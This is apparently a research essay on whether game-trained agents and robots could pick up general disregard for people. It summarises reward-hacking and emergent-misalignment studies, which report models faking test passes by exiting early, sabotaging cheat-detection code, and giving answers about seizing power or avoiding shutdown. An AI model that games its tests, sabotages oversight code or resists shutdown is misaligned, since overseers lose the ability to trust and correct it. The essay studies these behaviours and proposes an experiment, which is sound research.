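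A model can learn wider misconduct from examples in which nobody is harmed. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 examples of an assistant cheating at small, harmless tasks, for instance by filling its answer with the words a grader was looking for. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions. Some of these answers were about becoming a dictator or avoiding being shut down. The training examples are rather like footage of a player using exploits in a single-player game, where there is nobody to hurt.

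### When the rules allow it

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025 (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), reported that the effect can also arise during the kind of training that companies use for real products. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked.

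As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary preference training on chats made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic compares this with the party game Mafia, in which players lie to each other without anyone thinking them dishonest. Betley and colleagues' examples in which users asked for insecure code for a security class had a similar effect, because the assistant didn't betray those users by supplying it.

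Permission may work because it changes what an act implies about the person or model doing it. Suppose that 1% of players have no regard for other people, in or out of games. In a shooter, all of them shoot their opponents, but so do 90% of the other players. The chance that a player who shoots belongs to the uncaring group is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

The shooting hardly changes the estimate. But if half of the uncaring players burn down strangers' houses and only 1% of the others do, the chance that an arsonist is uncaring is about 34%. These invented numbers illustrate why a few hours of griefing might do more to teach a general disregard for others than thousands of hours of ordinary gunfights.

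That would be good news for companies that train on shooters. But an agent can benefit from permission only if something indicates that permission was given. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers told the model in a sentence that cheating was allowed. Footage of a demolition often has no sign of permission, and without one an agent can't learn that demolition is acceptable only with consent.

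In a shooter, the clearest sign that violence is allowed is the look of the game, with its crosshair, health bar and scoreboard. An agent could therefore learn to shoot in any setting that looks like a shooter. This context-bound habit is much safer than a general disregard for others, but it could still make the robot dangerous in the warehouse, where the camera picture has a crosshair and nobody has agreed to fight.

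A developer could try Anthropic's remedy more directly by attaching a written note to combat clips, stating that everyone in them has agreed to fight, and leaving the note out when the model controls a robot. This requires an agent that understands text. The prediction that it would work comes from language models, and no one has shown that it works on game footage.

### Why a video-trained agent might differ

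Language models are trained on many stories in which villains lie, steal and plot to take over the world. A model trained to do one of these things may take on the rest of the villain's character. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model less so.

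An agent trained only on video and button presses has probably learned much less about such characters. It may connect ramming with other rude driving, because the same players do both. But the footage shows those players only inside the game, so nothing in it links ramming a car with pushing a stranger in a corridor. An agent such as NitroGen is therefore more likely than a language model to learn habits that stay tied to one context.

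Such an agent could still endanger people without having learned to be malicious. In many single-player games, the passers-by are computer-controlled and it doesn't matter if the player runs into them, so an agent trained on those games may never have had reason to treat a person differently from a crate. If its developers then put it in a robot, it would disregard real people too.

The difference between language models and game agents is also shrinking. Agents built on language models, such as SIMA 2, start with whatever those models learned from text about heroes and villains, so the language-model results apply more directly to them.

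The share of bad conduct in the training data also differs. Betley and colleagues trained a finished model only on insecure code, whereas griefing might make up 1% of an agent's footage. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter were bad, though the threshold varied by subject. By that standard, rare griefing is unlikely to change an agent's whole disposition. Combat could easily exceed a quarter of the footage, however, so the risk of broader misconduct depends heavily on whether the agent can tell that the combat was allowed.

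### A test with paired scenes

An experiment could separate the two hypotheses by showing an agent the same situation twice, once as a game and once as ordinary life. The researchers would train three agents with the same design, one on peaceful first-person games, one on shooters, and one on peaceful games with some griefing added. They would then adapt all three to a simulated robot, using the same eight minutes of driving with nobody in view.

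In each test, the robot has to reach the end of a corridor while a person stands partly in the way, leaving enough room to pass. The layout stays the same, but the camera picture changes. The table gives the predictions for the shooter-trained agent, compared with the peaceful one.

| What the camera picture looks like | Context-bound habits | General disregard |
|---|---|---|
| A shooter | Many more collisions | Many more collisions |
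| A real corridor with a crosshair and health bar | Somewhat more | Many more |
| A real corridor with nothing added | No difference | Many more |

Half of the runs should have a box of the same size in place of the person, to show how often each agent hits things through clumsiness. General Intuition's robot clipped chairs and bins, and a clumsy robot will sometimes clip people too. Suppose the peaceful agent hits the box in 6% of runs but the person in only 2%, because it gives people more room. If the shooter-trained agent hits both in 6% of runs, it isn't giving people that extra room. If it hits the person more often than the box, it may be aiming for them. The researchers would need about 375 runs with a person for each agent to distinguish 2% from 6% reliably. They should also check that each agent usually reaches the end of the corridor, because an agent could avoid collisions simply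 by not moving.

Besides collisions, the researchers could log every trigger pull, even if it does nothing on this robot, since that would show an attempt to shoot. They could also look for harmless habits from shooter games. If the shooter-trained robot edges round the corners of an empty office and the one trained on peaceful games doesn't, combat habits are carrying over, and aggressive ones may too.

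Some scenes should offer a chance to harm people in ways the footage never showed, such as blocking a lift that someone is waiting to enter. If the agent trained on griefing did this more often than the peaceful agent, resemblance to a game would be a poor explanation. That result would be the closest equivalent to a model that learns to write insecure code and then recommends enslaving humanity.

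Researchers should also train an agent on footage in which the house owners visibly agree to the demolition. If permission has the same effect as it did for Anthropic, this agent should behave better in the real corridor than one trained on the same amount of demolition without consent.

Finally, the researchers should give the agents preference training in the plain corridor and repeat every test. After its correction, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversations but badly elsewhere. A robot might similarly learn to be careful in the plain corridor but still ram people when the crosshair reappears.
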